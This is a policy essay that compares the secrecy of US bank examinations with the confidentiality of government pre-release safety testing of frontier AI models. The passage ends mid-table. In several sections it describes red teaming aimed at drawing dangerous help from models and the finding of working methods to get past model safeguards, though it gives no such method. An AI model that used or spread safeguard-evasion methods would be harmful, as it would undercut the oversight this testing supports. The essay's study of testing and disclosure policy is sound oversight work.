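# Bank examination secrecy as a model for the confidentiality of government AI safety testing

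## How bank examinations are kept secret and how governments test AI models

Bank examination secrecy is the set of rules under which bank supervisors keep confidential what they learn when they inspect a bank. Three federal agencies do most of the inspecting in the United States: the Federal Reserve, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which charters and supervises national banks. Each has its own confidentiality regulation, and all three regulations limit a bank's freedom to share the results of its own examination. The protected material, usually called confidential supervisory information (CSI), includes what a supervisor creates or obtains in supervising a bank, such as examination reports, ratings and correspondence.

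Since 2023, public bodies in Britain and the United States have tested frontier AI models, which are among the most capable of their time, often before the developer releases them. The testers learn things about a model and its maker that outsiders do not know, and somebody has to decide who may see those findings. Bank supervision offers a loose precedent, since officials with deep access to private firms have long kept most of what they learn confidential. But the two activities rest on very different law, so a rule that works for one may fail for the other.

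### One examination, from the records to the rating

An examination is a supervisor's inspection of a bank's books, risks and management, ending in a report and a confidential rating. Financial supervisors can demand almost any company document, sit in on internal meetings and question staff, according to *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong that draws mainly on finance. Wills adds in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* that they may evaluate new products before launch and require changes when they see a worrying pattern.

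Supervision of a large bank is nearly continuous. The bank files daily, weekly, monthly and quarterly reports, and supervisory staff spend most of their time reading them. In 2014, according to the LessWrong essay, the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people assigned exclusively to each of the eight largest bank holding companies. The OCC tends to station staff permanently in bank offices, while British supervisors generally do not. Supervisors also periodically examine a single topic in depth. Federal Reserve examiners look first at how the bank identifies and manages its risks, but they leave the management itself to the bank. They examine the underlying data when a question is important enough, or when they suspect that the bank's own summary was inadequate or misleading. Much of this work is conversation, with questions such as "How did you get comfortable with that decision?"

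The examiners then write a report of examination, which includes a rating called CAMELS after the six things they score: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Each of these, and the bank as a whole, gets a grade from 1 (best) to 5. If management has to correct a weakness, the examiners send the bank a "matter requiring attention". If the bank fails to correct it, the supervisor can issue a formal enforcement order.

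Secrecy generally ends with the formal order. The Federal Reserve's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) exclude from confidential supervisory information (CSI) final orders that a statute requires the agencies to publish. The OCC (2026) gives the example of a consent order in a proposed revision of its own disclosure rules. The bank may not release the order until both sides have signed it, after which it is public. Most of what leads up to such an order, including the rating and the matters requiring attention, stays confidential.

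### Results that belong to the agency

The Federal Reserve defines confidential supervisory information (CSI) as nonpublic information covered by the bank supervision exemption of the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). This is the eighth of nine exemptions to FOIA, which otherwise opens federal records to anyone who asks. CSI includes any such information that the Board of Governors, the Federal Reserve's governing body, created or obtained for its supervisory, investigatory or enforcement work, plus anything "derived from or related to" that information.

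CSI remains protected when it appears in another document. If the minutes of a bank's board meeting mention the rating, that portion of the minutes is CSI, even though the bank wrote them and keeps them in its own files. But a document that the bank prepared for its own business purposes is not CSI while the bank holds it, although the examiners' copy is. A bank can therefore show an outsider its internal review of a loan portfolio, as long as the review does not reveal the examiners' views.

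The agencies also claim ownership of supervisory information. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, all CSI "remains the property of the Board", and anyone who holds it needs written permission from the Board's General Counsel to disclose it, with listed exceptions. The FDIC's *Disclosure of Information* (1995) contains the same claim over what that agency calls exempt records, including all copies, as does the OCC's rule (2024) over "non-public OCC information". The labels differ, but the effect is similar. Even a bank needs the agency's permission to read its own report, since the Federal Reserve's rule provides only that the Board "may" disclose CSI about a bank to that bank.

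Once it has the report, the bank can share it with its directors, officers and employees where business requires, and with its outside lawyers and auditors for their work. Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*, written for small banks before the Federal Reserve's 2020 revision, says a bank may not show CSI to the insurer underwriting liability cover for its directors, to a potential buyer of the bank, or to a private litigant who serves a subpoena. It also rules out most consultants, but the Federal Reserve now lets a bank share CSI with contractors who sign a written agreement to protect it. The ban covers good results too, so a bank cannot advertise a top rating.

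The agencies restrict disclosure of CSI even under subpoena. Under the Federal Reserve's rule, someone who receives a demand for CSI must inform the Board's General Counsel, appear at the appointed time and place, and "respectfully decline" to hand anything over. If the court then orders disclosure, the person must keep declining and report back to the Board, unless the order comes from a federal court before which the Board has had the opportunity to oppose disclosure.

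In a bulletin to banks, the OCC (2026) justifies confidentiality on the grounds that supervision depends on the candid exchange of information. It also thinks the present rules go too far. Its current regulation refers to possible criminal penalties for unauthorized disclosure. The OCC now proposes to delete that reference and to claim ownership only of information in its own possession. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed letting banks share more confidential information without prior approval, according to Orrick's *FDIC proposes expanded sharing of confidential information without prior approval* (2026).

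### What a test of an AI model involves

Pre-deployment testing means testing a model's abilities and safeguards before its public release. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* gives the fullest official description. It was written by the British government's AI testing body, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), then called the AI Safety Institute. AISI tested whether models could help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks, whether they had effects on people such as manipulation, and whether they could carry out long sequences of actions unaided. It also looked for weaknesses in the safeguards meant to stop a model from complying with harmful requests.

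The cheapest method is automated testing. Testers give the model sets of questions, and a second model grades the answers against a rubric written by human experts. For cyber skills, AISI often gives the model software tools and a target computer system, and the model succeeds if it finds a "flag", a piece of text that testers have hidden in the system. In expert red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model, either by following the steps of a set scenario or by starting from a broad goal. The slowest method is the human uplift study, which compares how people do on a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as internet search.

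AISI arranged these methods in three tiers, which it called a work in progress. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks including time to check and write up the results. If the results are concerning or surprising, a second round with manual work takes another week or two. A large jump in capability calls for full red teaming and possibly uplift studies, over several weeks.

How much testers can find depends on the access the developer gives them. A tester with only the public version of a model may see it refuse a question it could have answered. Under the American agreements, developers may supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing agreements*. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studied dangerous capabilities, asked for more access.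 It told the US government in a public comment that auditors need as much access as a thief would have after stealing the model's architecture and parameters.

A finding from such a test is anything the tester learns or concludes about the model or its developer, such as the model's success rate on cyber tasks compared with that of human experts, or a working method for getting around a safeguard. Findings differ from CAMELS ratings, which grade a firm on a scale that has been in use for decades, because AI testers mostly measure a product and are still developing their methods. AISI declined to treat its results as certification because it thought the science was too young to support a confident assurance that any system is safe.

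### Who tests, and under what agreements

AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency within the Commerce Department. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under a 2023 executive order, and the Trump administration renamed it. The British and American institutes signed a memorandum of understanding and began joint testing.

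CAISI gets access to models by agreement with each developer. It signed the first two agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024, and MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated them to reflect the new administration's priorities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed on May 5, 2026. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* reports that the agreements provide for tests before release, assessments afterward and joint research.

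A month later, on June 2, 2026, the President brought in the national security agencies by signing Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). Section 3, which covers testing, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to set up two things in consultation with several other offices, including NIST.

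One is a classified benchmarking process for the cyber capabilities of AI models. The agencies set a threshold, and the Director of the NSA decides whether a model reaches it and becomes a "covered frontier model". The Director consults the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA on that decision. The list does not include NIST, CAISI's parent agency. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a developer might not receive the full assessment of its own model, whereas a bank routinely receives its examination report.

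The other is a voluntary framework, which the government settled in August 2026 but has not published. The order requires the framework to let a developer ask whether a model under development counts as covered, give the government access to a covered model, and help choose the "trusted partners" that will use the model before general release. Access lasts for up to 30 days before the planned release to those partners. By AISI's tiers, 30 days is enough for automated tests and a round of manual work, but a full program of red teaming and uplift studies could take the whole period.

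The order addresses secrecy only in its clause on access, which is subject to "appropriate confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider-risk, and intellectual-property protection, use, and nondisclosure requirements". On a plain reading, these terms protect the developer's model from leaks and misuse by the government. The order does not assign ownership of the findings or stop a developer from announcing them. By contrast, the most distinctive feature of bank examination secrecy is that it restricts what the inspected bank can disclose.

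Section 3 of the order ends with a disclaimer that nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. The disclaimer covers only what Section 3 authorizes, and Section 5 leaves the agencies' other legal powers unchanged. Under Section 5, the order also creates no right that a party could enforce in court against the government. A developer worried about leaks would therefore have to rely on its own agreement or on a statute, rather than on the order's promise of confidentiality.

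### Where the comparison comes from

People first looked to bank supervision as a model for access to AI systems. In March 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), another Commerce Department agency, published a report on AI accountability. Its section on outside access, *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), cites a comment from ARC, which was concerned with how much auditors get to see. ARC pointed to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's practice of placing a team inside every major bank in the city. The NTIA had asked for useful regulatory analogs, among other things, and received more than 1,440 comments, so a single reference to bank examiners is only a small start for the comparison.

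Academic work has taken the same direction. Schuett and colleagues, in *From Principles to Rules* (2024), suggest that some regulators might sit permanently in developers' offices. Wills's *Regulatory Supervision of Frontier AI Developers* (2025) develops the idea furthest. Wills defines supervision as wide powers to gather information combined with discretion over how to act on it, traces both to bank oversight, and would use them only where no other form of regulation would work. Wills discusses secrecy mainly as a security problem, because a supervisor who holds developers' secrets becomes a target for hackers. Anderljung and colleagues' *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) had already proposed remedies that don't depend on the banking model: collecting only what is clearly necessary, keeping it under clear retention policies and showing it to few people.

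The LessWrong essay comes closer, noting in passing that supervisors win cooperation by promising confidentiality. It lists the resulting secrecy among the conditions that let a supervisor become too lenient or too demanding without anyone noticing.

The most direct link to bank secrecy law comes from a 2026 paper on a different problem, how officials brief banks about AI risks. On April 7 of that year, the Treasury Secretary and the Chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had declined to release to the public because of its skill at finding software flaws. The meeting left no written record. Shah, in *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* (2026), argues that officials should write a summary of such briefings for those who attend, and could keep it confidential under the bank examination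 privilege, which shields supervisory communications in litigation. The privilege obviously applied there because the officials supervised the banks they were briefing, a relationship that is absent when CAISI sends a report to an AI developer. These works do not apply the CSI rules to the findings of AI tests, so most conclusions about doing so have to be inferred from the two sets of rules.

### What the difference in law changes

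Banks cannot refuse examination, because supervisors have access by statute, and that power does not depend on the confidentiality rules. CAISI depends on developers to give it access. Confidentiality is part of what developers get in return, so they have a say over the terms that banks do not. A government that wanted to publish more would have to persuade developers or ask the legislature for the power to compel them. Wills favors a statute that would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision.

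Agreements also bind fewer people than the Federal Reserve rule, which applies to anyone who receives CSI or "otherwise possesses" it, including people who never dealt with the Board. A contract between CAISI and a developer ordinarily binds only those two parties. If a finding reached a trusted partner's subcontractor, the subcontractor would have to keep it secret only if it had signed an agreement, or if the finding was classified or protected by another law.

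Agreements are also easier to change than rules, and the changes are made out of public view. When the OCC proposed loosening its rules in August 2026, it published the full text and took comments until October 5. Axios reports that after CAISI reworked its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, a spokesperson told reporters that they now reflected "updated MOUs".

The remaining difference is timing. Examiners follow a large bank all year, while government testers see most of a model in the weeks around its release. The LessWrong essay argues that this is a serious gap because the gravest future risks will come from models that developers use internally before any release. The release date also matters for confidentiality. Outsiders have no particular day on which they most need a CAMELS rating, but they most need findings about a new model around its release, when customers, other governments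 and the operators of exposed computer systems all have to decide what to do.

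## First decide what the secrecy is for

If outsiders most need findings about a new model around its release, a rule that withholds them then needs a good reason. Bank supervisors have given several reasons for their secrecy, and each supports a different rule. Preventing bank runs is a reason to hide bad news about a bank's soundness, while protecting business secrets is a reason to hide how a firm works, even when the findings are good. Anyone who borrows the bank rules for AI testing has to ask which of these reasons still apply.

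### What Congress heard in the 1960s

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, gave an early account of the reasons for this secrecy in *Consumers Union of United States, Inc. v. Heimann* (1978), a ruling on FOIA's bank supervision exemption. In 1976 Consumers Union, a nonprofit that advises consumers, learned that the OCC had found substantial violations of the Truth in Lending rules on consumer credit among national banks in New England. It asked for the documents. The OCC published the general results without naming the banks and refused to release the rest.

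Consumers Union argued that Congress had created the exemption to prevent runs, and that a report on consumer credit would not cause one. The court agreed about the main purpose. Judge Tamm wrote for the majority that Congress had worried that frank evaluations "might undermine public confidence and cause unwarranted runs on banks". He also found a secondary purpose of keeping banks cooperating with their examiners. But Consumers Union lost because the statute exempts examination reports whatever their subject.

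Chief Judge Wright agreed with the result but thought the history was less clear. He cited 1964 testimony in which the OCC's chief counsel, Robert Bloom, also said that disclosure would be competitively unfair to banks and would threaten their officials' privacy. The American Bankers Association had added that many statements in examination reports are preliminary.

The case shows how an exemption can be drafted too broadly. Congress passed this one in 1966, two years before the Truth in Lending Act, and because it protects a type of document, it later covered reports that had little to do with a bank's soundness. Wright saw some merit in a clear line, since judges are badly placed to guess which documents might cause a panic. But a rule that made every AI finding secret because some findings would help attackers would also be too broad.

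### How a false alarm can ruin a sound bank

In a bank run, depositors rush to withdraw because each fears that others will withdraw first. Suppose a bank owes 100 depositors $1 each. It has lent the money out, and the loans will return $110 if the bank holds them until they fall due, but only $70 if it has to sell them today. The bank is sound, because if everybody waits, it can pay all 100 depositors and keep $10 for its owners.

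Now suppose a rumor brings all 100 depositors to the counter. The bank sells its loans for $70 and pays the first 70 people in line, and the other 30 get nothing. The forced sale destroys $40 of value, although nothing was wrong with the loans.

The bank becomes unable to repay everyone long before all its depositors leave. If 17 withdraw, it sells about 24% of its loans, and the rest will return roughly $83.29, just enough for the 83 who stayed. If 18 withdraw, the remaining loans will return $81.71, but the bank owes $82. From then on, each withdrawal comes partly at the expense of those who wait. A depositor who expects more than 17 others to leave therefore does better to join them, even knowing that the loans are good.

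*Bank Runs With and Without Bank Failure* (Correia, Luck and Verner, 2026) credits the standard theory of such runs to a 1983 paper by the economists Diamond and Dybvig. The theory explains why supervisors worry about publishing even an accurate report. Readers might misunderstand it, or might expect other people to, and a later correction would not bring back the $40.

### Why customers can leave a model without causing a run

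Suppose instead that 100 companies subscribe to an AI model, and a government tester reports that its safeguards against cyber misuse are weak. Sixty of the companies cancel. The model still works as well as before for the other 40, because the developer does not have to sell anything to let customers leave. A company that thinks the weakness is irrelevant to its own work therefore has no reason to cancel just because others did.

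The developer does lose revenue, and if it loses enough it may raise prices or retire the model. But that takes time, and meanwhile the developer can repair the safeguard or dispute the finding, and customers can come back. Makers of cars and medicines face the same risk when a regulator publishes bad safety news. This contrast with banks is an inference from how the two businesses work, without data on how AI customers behave.

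A developer that relied on short-term loans could face something closer to a run if its lenders refused to renew them. But that danger would come from how it had borrowed, and any heavily indebted company shares it. It would be odd to keep findings about a model secret for that reason when other indebted companies get no such protection.

### How strong the run argument is for banks

The Great Depression provides an unusually clean test of how publicity affects banks. In February 1932 a new federal agency, the Reconstruction Finance Corporation (RFC), began lending to struggling banks in secret. On August 22 the clerk of the House of Representatives, South Trimble, unexpectedly released the names of some borrowers, and newspapers printed them. *Liquidity from Two Lending Facilities* (Anbil and Vossmeyer, 2017) reports that the first list covered only loans the RFC had approved between July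 21 and July 31, because Trimble had no other names. Banks with slightly earlier loans stayed off it. Since the date of the loan, not the health of the bank, decided which names appeared, comparing the two groups comes close to isolating the effect of publicity.

Anbil (2018), in *Managing stigma during a financial crisis*, made that comparison and found that depositors withdrew more from the banks on the lists. Vossmeyer (2016), in *Analysis of Stigma and Bank Behavior*, cites a 2015 draft of Anbil's work as finding that publicity lowered the named banks' ratio of deposits to assets by 5–7%. An earlier version of Anbil's study, *Managing Stigma during a Financial Crisis* (2017), reports that the stigma wore off for the first banks named once later lists came out. But Vossmeyer also cites a 2001 study of the episode, by Mason, that found positive effects from publication.

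New York's bank regulators tried the opposite policy a year later. After the national bank holiday of 1933, they stopped publishing the balance sheets of state-chartered banks for two years, while the regulator of national banks continued to publish. Anderson and Copeland (2019), in *Information Management in Times of Crisis*, found that the state-chartered banks lost significantly fewer deposits in 1933. The difference disappeared in 1934, after federal deposit insurance began. Insured depositors no longer have an incentive to monitor their bank, according to Liberty Street Economics, the research blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. They get their money back however many others withdraw, so they don't need to hurry. By the time Congress passed the FOIA exemption, ordinary depositors had had that protection for three decades.

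The closest modern evidence on publishing supervisors' own conclusions comes from 1989 and 1990, when Congress made regulators publish their formal enforcement orders during a banking crisis. This was a severe test, because an order over a bank's soundness generally meant that supervisors seriously feared it would fail. Jordan, Peek and Rosengren studied 35 listed bank holding companies in *The Impact of Greater Bank Disclosure Amidst a Banking Crisis*, a 1999 working paper revised for a journal in 2000. They used a year of earlier trading to estimate how each company's shares normally moved with the market, then measured how far the shares departed from that pattern in the three days around the announcement.

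The shares fell by about 5% on average. Total deposits fell by 1.7% in the quarter of the announcement, and large time deposits, which insurance protects least, fell by 10.3%. There were no runs, and the alarm did not spread widely. After the first order in New England, at Bank of Boston, shares in the rivals with the most commercial real estate loans fell by 6.06%, while shares in those with the fewest fell by a statistically insignificant 0.24%. Investors apparently used the news to work out which other banks had the same problem. The sample leaves out four companies whose shares had already fallen below $2, so the weakest banks may have fared worse.

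Kleymenova and Tomy found in *Disclosure of Supervisory Actions and Deposit Volatility* that depositors who leave after such an order move their money mainly to neighboring banks, and that deposits return in the years after the order ends.

Correia and colleagues used language models to search historical newspapers and identified 3,984 runs on American banks between 1863 and 1934. Runs on banks in the weakest tenth by financial health ended in failure 59% of the time, while runs on banks in the strongest tenth seldom did. They also found 53 runs on national banks that newspapers blamed on misinformation or confusion. Only 11% of those runs ended in failure, and the banks that failed were weak or fraudulent.

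Sound banks could survive runs in ways that the numerical example omits. Some borrowed from other banks, some raised money from their owners, and some temporarily suspended withdrawals. In the example, anyone willing to lend $100 against loans that will return $110 would stop the run. Banks that suspended withdrawals often underwent an examination to show depositors that they were solvent. So publishing an examiner's conclusion sometimes helped to end a run, a benefit missing from the usual argument for secrecy.

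More recent evidence gives supervisors better grounds for worry. New York Fed researchers studied the 2023 bank runs, which began with Silicon Valley Bank, and found that news coverage shaped investors' view of a bank's risk at least as much as the bank's actual condition did. According to the ABA Banking Journal (2025), even stale news seemed to help investors "focus collectively on certain banks". A leaked rating could do the same. *Let the Light Shine on Bank Supervisors' Examination Ratings* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2024), however, argues that opacity itself undermines financial stability, because investors cannot price risks they cannot see.

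On balance, troubled banks lose deposits because of disclosure, and the danger is greatest when depositors are uninsured and already frightened. That is a fair reason to keep a weak bank's rating secret during a panic, but a much weaker reason to keep every examination report secret for decades, and almost no reason for secrecy about AI models.

### The share price of a listed developer

If a developer's shares trade on a stock exchange, an adverse finding about one of its models could move the price within minutes. This differs from a bank run because shareholders cannot demand cash from the company for their shares. They have to find a buyer, and the sale leaves the developer with the same staff, computers and models. A lower share price can make it more expensive to raise new capital, but this harms the developer much more slowly than a run drains a bank of cash.

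The bank evidence also suggests that such price falls mostly reflect what investors have learned. Jordan and colleagues found that shares fell by an average of 8.39% at the four companies that had reported no quarterly loss in the year before the order. The average fall was only 1.36% at the nine with three loss-making quarters, where investors already expected trouble. The losses did not reverse over the following month, whereas one would expect a reversal if investors had simply panicked.

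Officials, the developer's staff and trusted partners may know about a secret finding before investors do, and any of them could trade on it. Longer secrecy gives them more time to do so. Protecting shareholders is therefore a reason to control trading while a finding is secret and to release it to everyone at once.

### Weaknesses that attackers could use

In AI testing, the closest parallel to a bank run is an attack on an unfixed weakness. Publication could cause harm quickly, and the victims may have done nothing wrong. But the danger usually passes. Suppose testers find a way on March 1 to make a model help with cyberattacks that it would normally refuse. If they publish the method that day, any attacker can use it. On March 20 the developer installs a fix that works. After that, the method is of little use to attackers, but publishing it can still show customers how strong the safeguard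 was and how quickly the developer responded.

This reason therefore justifies only temporary secrecy, and the rule has to specify whose repair ends it. If the finding is that a model can break into a widely used program, changing the model may not be enough, because other models may soon have the same ability. The company that maintains the program has to fix it, and the organizations that run it have to install the fix. The rule also needs a final deadline, or a developer could keep a finding secret by never fixing the problem. Security researchers commonly handle flaws in ordinary software this way, telling the maker first and publishing after a fix or a deadline. A few details, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon, stay dangerous after any repair and need lasting protection.

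Even bank supervisors are beginning to accept time limits on secrecy. The rule the OCC proposed in August 2026 would provide for the release of certain older confidential supervisory information.

The US government has instead kept the whole August 2026 framework unpublished. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, accepts that evaluators should not release anything that would help with a cyberattack. But it argues that "specific, targeted restrictions" can address that risk, and that nothing justifies hiding the definition of a covered model or the criteria for evaluating one. That seems right about the definition. The criteria are a little harder, since a developer that knew the exact test questions could prepare a model for them. But the government can keep the questions secret and still publish the standard that a model has to meet.

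### Frank answers and business secrets

The second purpose the court found in *Heimann*, keeping banks cooperative, may fit AI testing better than banking. Wright thought the argument had "very limited force", because the OCC could compel banks to cooperate and charge them for the cost. CAISI has no such power over developers, so a developer that dislikes the terms can be less candid or refuse to share its model.

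The RFC depended on volunteers too, and publicity drove many of them away. Vossmeyer found that the number of new applicants among banks in five states fell from 3.45 a day before the names were published to 0.60 a day afterward, and stayed low until deposit insurance arrived. The parallel is loose, because a bank that applied to the RFC was admitting that it needed help, whereas a testing agreement carries no such stigma. Developers have more to fear from what the testers write than from the disclosure that they were tested.

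Bloom's point about competition applies to AI testing with little change. Government testers may learn how a developer trained its model, how the safeguards work or what it plans to release next. A rival that learned these details could copy them, and the developer could not regain its advantage. But this argument justifies secrecy only for that kind of detail. A model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks reveals little about how the developer built it, and once the model is public, rivals can run similar tests themselves.

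Consumers Union faced a similar problem and narrowed its request to exclude bank customers' names and transaction details. The narrower request mainly sought to learn which banks had broken the rules. An AI agency could similarly remove technical details and publish the conclusion. Where the conclusion cannot be separated from those details, for instance because a safeguard's failure makes sense only to someone who knows its design, protecting the business secret is a better reason to withhold the finding.

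### Judgments that may turn out to be wrong

The bankers' complaint about preliminary statements has gained strong support since the 1960s. After the bank holiday of 1933, the government reopened banks in stages, and the public judged each bank's health by how soon it reopened, which was an unreliable guide. In *Signals and Stigmas from Banking Interventions*, Jaremski, Richardson and Vossmeyer (2023) found that deposits grew faster at banks that reopened quickly than at comparable or stronger banks that reopened a few days or weeks later. The stigma of reopening late lasted for a decade. They found no measurable effect on how fast local economies recovered, so the harm was mainly that some banks were unfairly disadvantaged relative to others.

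AI test results are at least as provisional, as AISI acknowledges. A tester may score a model too low because the tools were set up badly, or miss an ability that another team finds a month later. Such errors can hurt a developer or flatter it. Testers should let the developer check the facts before publication, state how confident they are and correct mistakes prominently. The time this takes may justify a delay of some weeks. The risk of error may also justify never publishing an individual tester's rough notes, but it doesn't justify withholding a result that has passed the checks.

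Secrecy does not reliably prevent this kind of unfairness, because people also draw conclusions from events they can see. In 1933 the damaging signal was just a date. Bill Dudley, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, gives a current example in his column *If Only We Knew the Problems Facing America's Banks* (Advisor Perspectives, 2024). Some confidential agreements with supervisors typically prevent a bank from making acquisitions, and mergers have occasionally collapsed without public explanation. A developer that announced a new model, gave the government access and then postponed the release would prompt similar guesswork. A short official statement might be fairer to that developer than silence.

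### Who bears the harm, and whether anyone can undo it

Deposit insurance makes bank secrecy easier to accept. A small depositor who never learns the bank's CAMELS rating still gets the money back if the bank fails. Bank trouble also hurts other people, and Correia and colleagues estimate that runs on weak banks reduced a measure of local manufacturing by 5%. But the most direct losses usually fall on depositors, lenders and shareholders, who chose to deal with the bank.

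AI can harm people who have no relation to the developer. A criminal might use a model to break into the computers of a hospital that has never bought an AI product. The hospital has no subscription to cancel, and no equivalent of deposit insurance will cover its losses. It can update its software or disconnect vulnerable machines, but only if someone warns it in time. Secrecy that spares the developer embarrassment could leave the hospital exposed. A private warning would help, but the government can send one only to organizations it has thought of.

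Some developers also publish a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run the model. A weak bank can raise more capital after an examination, and a developer that runs a model on its own machines can change it or switch it off. But the developer cannot change or switch off copies of the weights that other people have made. Those people can keep using the old version and try to remove its safeguards.

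For models whose weights are released publicly, a finding is most valuable before the release, when the developer can still decide to delay it. After the release, secrecy cannot be set to end when the developer fixes the weakness, because the fix will not reach copies that others already hold. The deadline has to depend instead on how long likely victims need to prepare. There is also less to gain from delaying disclosure, since attackers who have the weights can search for the same weakness themselves for as long as they like.

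### The best case for broad secrecy

Someone who favors broad secrecy could accept all of this and still object to publishing some findings while withholding others. Suppose CAISI published reports on nine models within a month of release and nothing on a tenth. Attackers would guess that the missing report described an unfixed weakness, and they would know which model to study. If CAISI never published any reports, the lack of one would reveal nothing about a particular model. Gorton and Ordoñez (2016) reach a related conclusion about banks in *Fighting Crises*. In their theory, keeping the names of emergency borrowers secret is desirable in a financial crisis.

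Officials might also write more bluntly if they knew their words would stay private. Dudley wants regulators to publish more of their actions against banks, but Future of Capitalism's *Dudley Pushes Transparency in Bank Regulation* (2024) quotes his warning that immediate disclosure could make supervisors hesitate to issue negative findings. And as long as testing is voluntary, a developer may find a single promise of complete confidentiality easier to accept than an argument over each result.

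The evidence on how publication affects officials is mixed. *Observing Enforcement* examined what changed once regulators had to publish their orders. It found that regulators issued more orders and intervened sooner, the opposite of what Dudley feared. But the orders also became longer and contained more boilerplate, so officials may have become more guarded in their writing. Published orders are also final decisions, and the pressure could be greater on an examiner who is still forming a view.

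Publishing on every model at the same interval and in the same form would partly solve the problem of telltale silence. If every early report leaves out the details of unrepaired weaknesses, an omission reveals little about any one model. But readers would learn less at release than they might want, and a late report would still attract attention. The case for broad secrecy therefore succeeds against a system in which officials decide whether to publish each finding individually. It also supports strong protection for testers' notes and for what developers tell testers in confidence, at least while the government cannot compel access. It is a much weaker reason to hide which models the government tested, or a checked result about a weakness that the developer has already repaired.

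## Getting developers to tell testers what they know

Keeping developers' disclosures secret is worthwhile only if it leads them to disclose more. Bank supervisors have long argued that secrecy makes bankers more candid, meaning more willing to tell examiners about problems the examiners might not find on their own. Examiners rely heavily on conversation, and bankers have a reason not to admit a problem if they expect the admission to reach newspapers or a plaintiff's lawyer.

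### What the court said in 1992

Judge Douglas Ginsburg, writing for the D.C. Circuit, set out the argument in *In Re Subpoena Served Upon the Comptroller of the Currency* (1992). Shareholders of Fleet/Norstar, a bank holding company, had accused its officers of making falsely optimistic statements about its bad loans. They subpoenaed the OCC and the Federal Reserve for examination reports and for the examiners' notes of interviews with bank staff. The trial judge ordered the agencies to produce any report they had already given to the bank, and suggested that they not send the bank documents they wanted to keep secret.

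The appeals court rejected this reasoning because a bank has to read the examiners' criticism before it can respond. Ginsburg described supervision as a long exchange of comment and response that seldom ends in formal action. In 1991 the OCC supervised about 3,800 national banks and issued 83 cease-and-desist orders. Since the two sides settle almost everything else by talking, managers must be "open and forthcoming" and examiners must be frank. Ginsburg concluded that these conditions "simply could not be met as well" without a privilege, a legal right to keep communications out of a lawsuit.

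The court supported this claim about behavior with earlier cases rather than data. The privilege it upheld is also narrower than the argument for it. It covers the agency's opinions and recommendations but not plain facts, and the court made the agencies hand over the factual parts of their interview notes. So if a banker told an examiner that a borrower had stopped paying, the shareholders' lawyers could learn that fact, while the examiner's opinion of the loan might stay secret. A judge can order even opinions disclosed for good cause. The factors the judge must weigh include whether disclosure would make government employees timid, but not whether it would make bankers timid.

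The privilege also doesn't belong to the banker. In a 1997 letter, the OCC claimed it as its own and directed a bank's lawyers not to give a court 12 years of examination reports. The D.C. Circuit had already told trial judges in 1993 to construe such privileges strictly and not to rely only on the Federal Reserve's own secrecy rules. *Why the Bank Examination Privilege Doesn't Work as Intended* notes that secrecy is hard to preserve once a private party sues the bank. Bankers therefore confide in examiners under a promise of secrecy that works well against reporters but less well in court.

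### Other reasons bankers talk

Secrecy is only one of several reasons for a banker to be candid with examiners. Supervisors can demand the bank's records, so keeping quiet about a problem may only postpone its discovery. The federal banking agencies also claim the power to compel documents covered by attorney-client privilege, although *Banking Regulators' Examination Authority Does Not Override Attorney-Client Privilege* disputes this.

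Lying to examiners is also a crime. Federal law punishes anyone who knowingly makes a material false statement to a federal agency, and separate statutes cover false entries in a bank's books and obstruction of an examination. The false-statement law also applies to lies told to CAISI. But courts generally punish silence under that law only when another rule required the person to speak, so a developer that never mentions a weakness runs little risk of prosecution under it.

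A banker who hides a loss this year will also face the same agency next year, and its examiners can lower the bank's grade for management. Developers return to CAISI with each new model, so they too have a reputation to protect. But CAISI gives no grade, and a developer that dislikes the relationship can end it.

Finally, Congress removed one legal risk of handing over documents. Normally, a company that voluntarily shows its lawyer's advice to an outsider may lose the right to keep that advice out of later lawsuits. But under 12 U.S.C. 1828(x), a person who gives privileged information to a bank supervisor during supervision keeps the privilege against everyone else. This rule protects the bank's own privileges, such as attorney-client privilege, whereas the bank examination privilege protects the agency's opinions.

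The bank statute does not cover material that a developer gives to CAISI. If a developer's lawyers investigate a safeguard failure and write a memo about its causes, that memo may be the most useful document the testers could read, but the lawyers have good reason to advise against sharing it. The law firm Ropes & Gray similarly warns that litigants might subpoena what companies submit to the software vulnerability clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 creates. Section 1828(x) would be one of the easier parts of bank law to borrow, since a similar rule would encourage developers to share material with testers without stopping the testers from publishing their own conclusions.

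### When telling costs less than silence

An example with invented numbers shows how these pressures combine. A developer knows of a weakness that government testers might miss. If it tells them, it must delay the release for repairs, which costs it 10, and a leak would cost it another 50. If it stays silent, it loses nothing unless the testers find the weakness, when it would face the same delay plus a penalty.

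Cost of telling = 10 + (chance of a leak × 50)

Cost of silence = chance of discovery × (10 + penalty)

| Situation | Leak risk | Discovery chance | Penalty | Cost of telling | Cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
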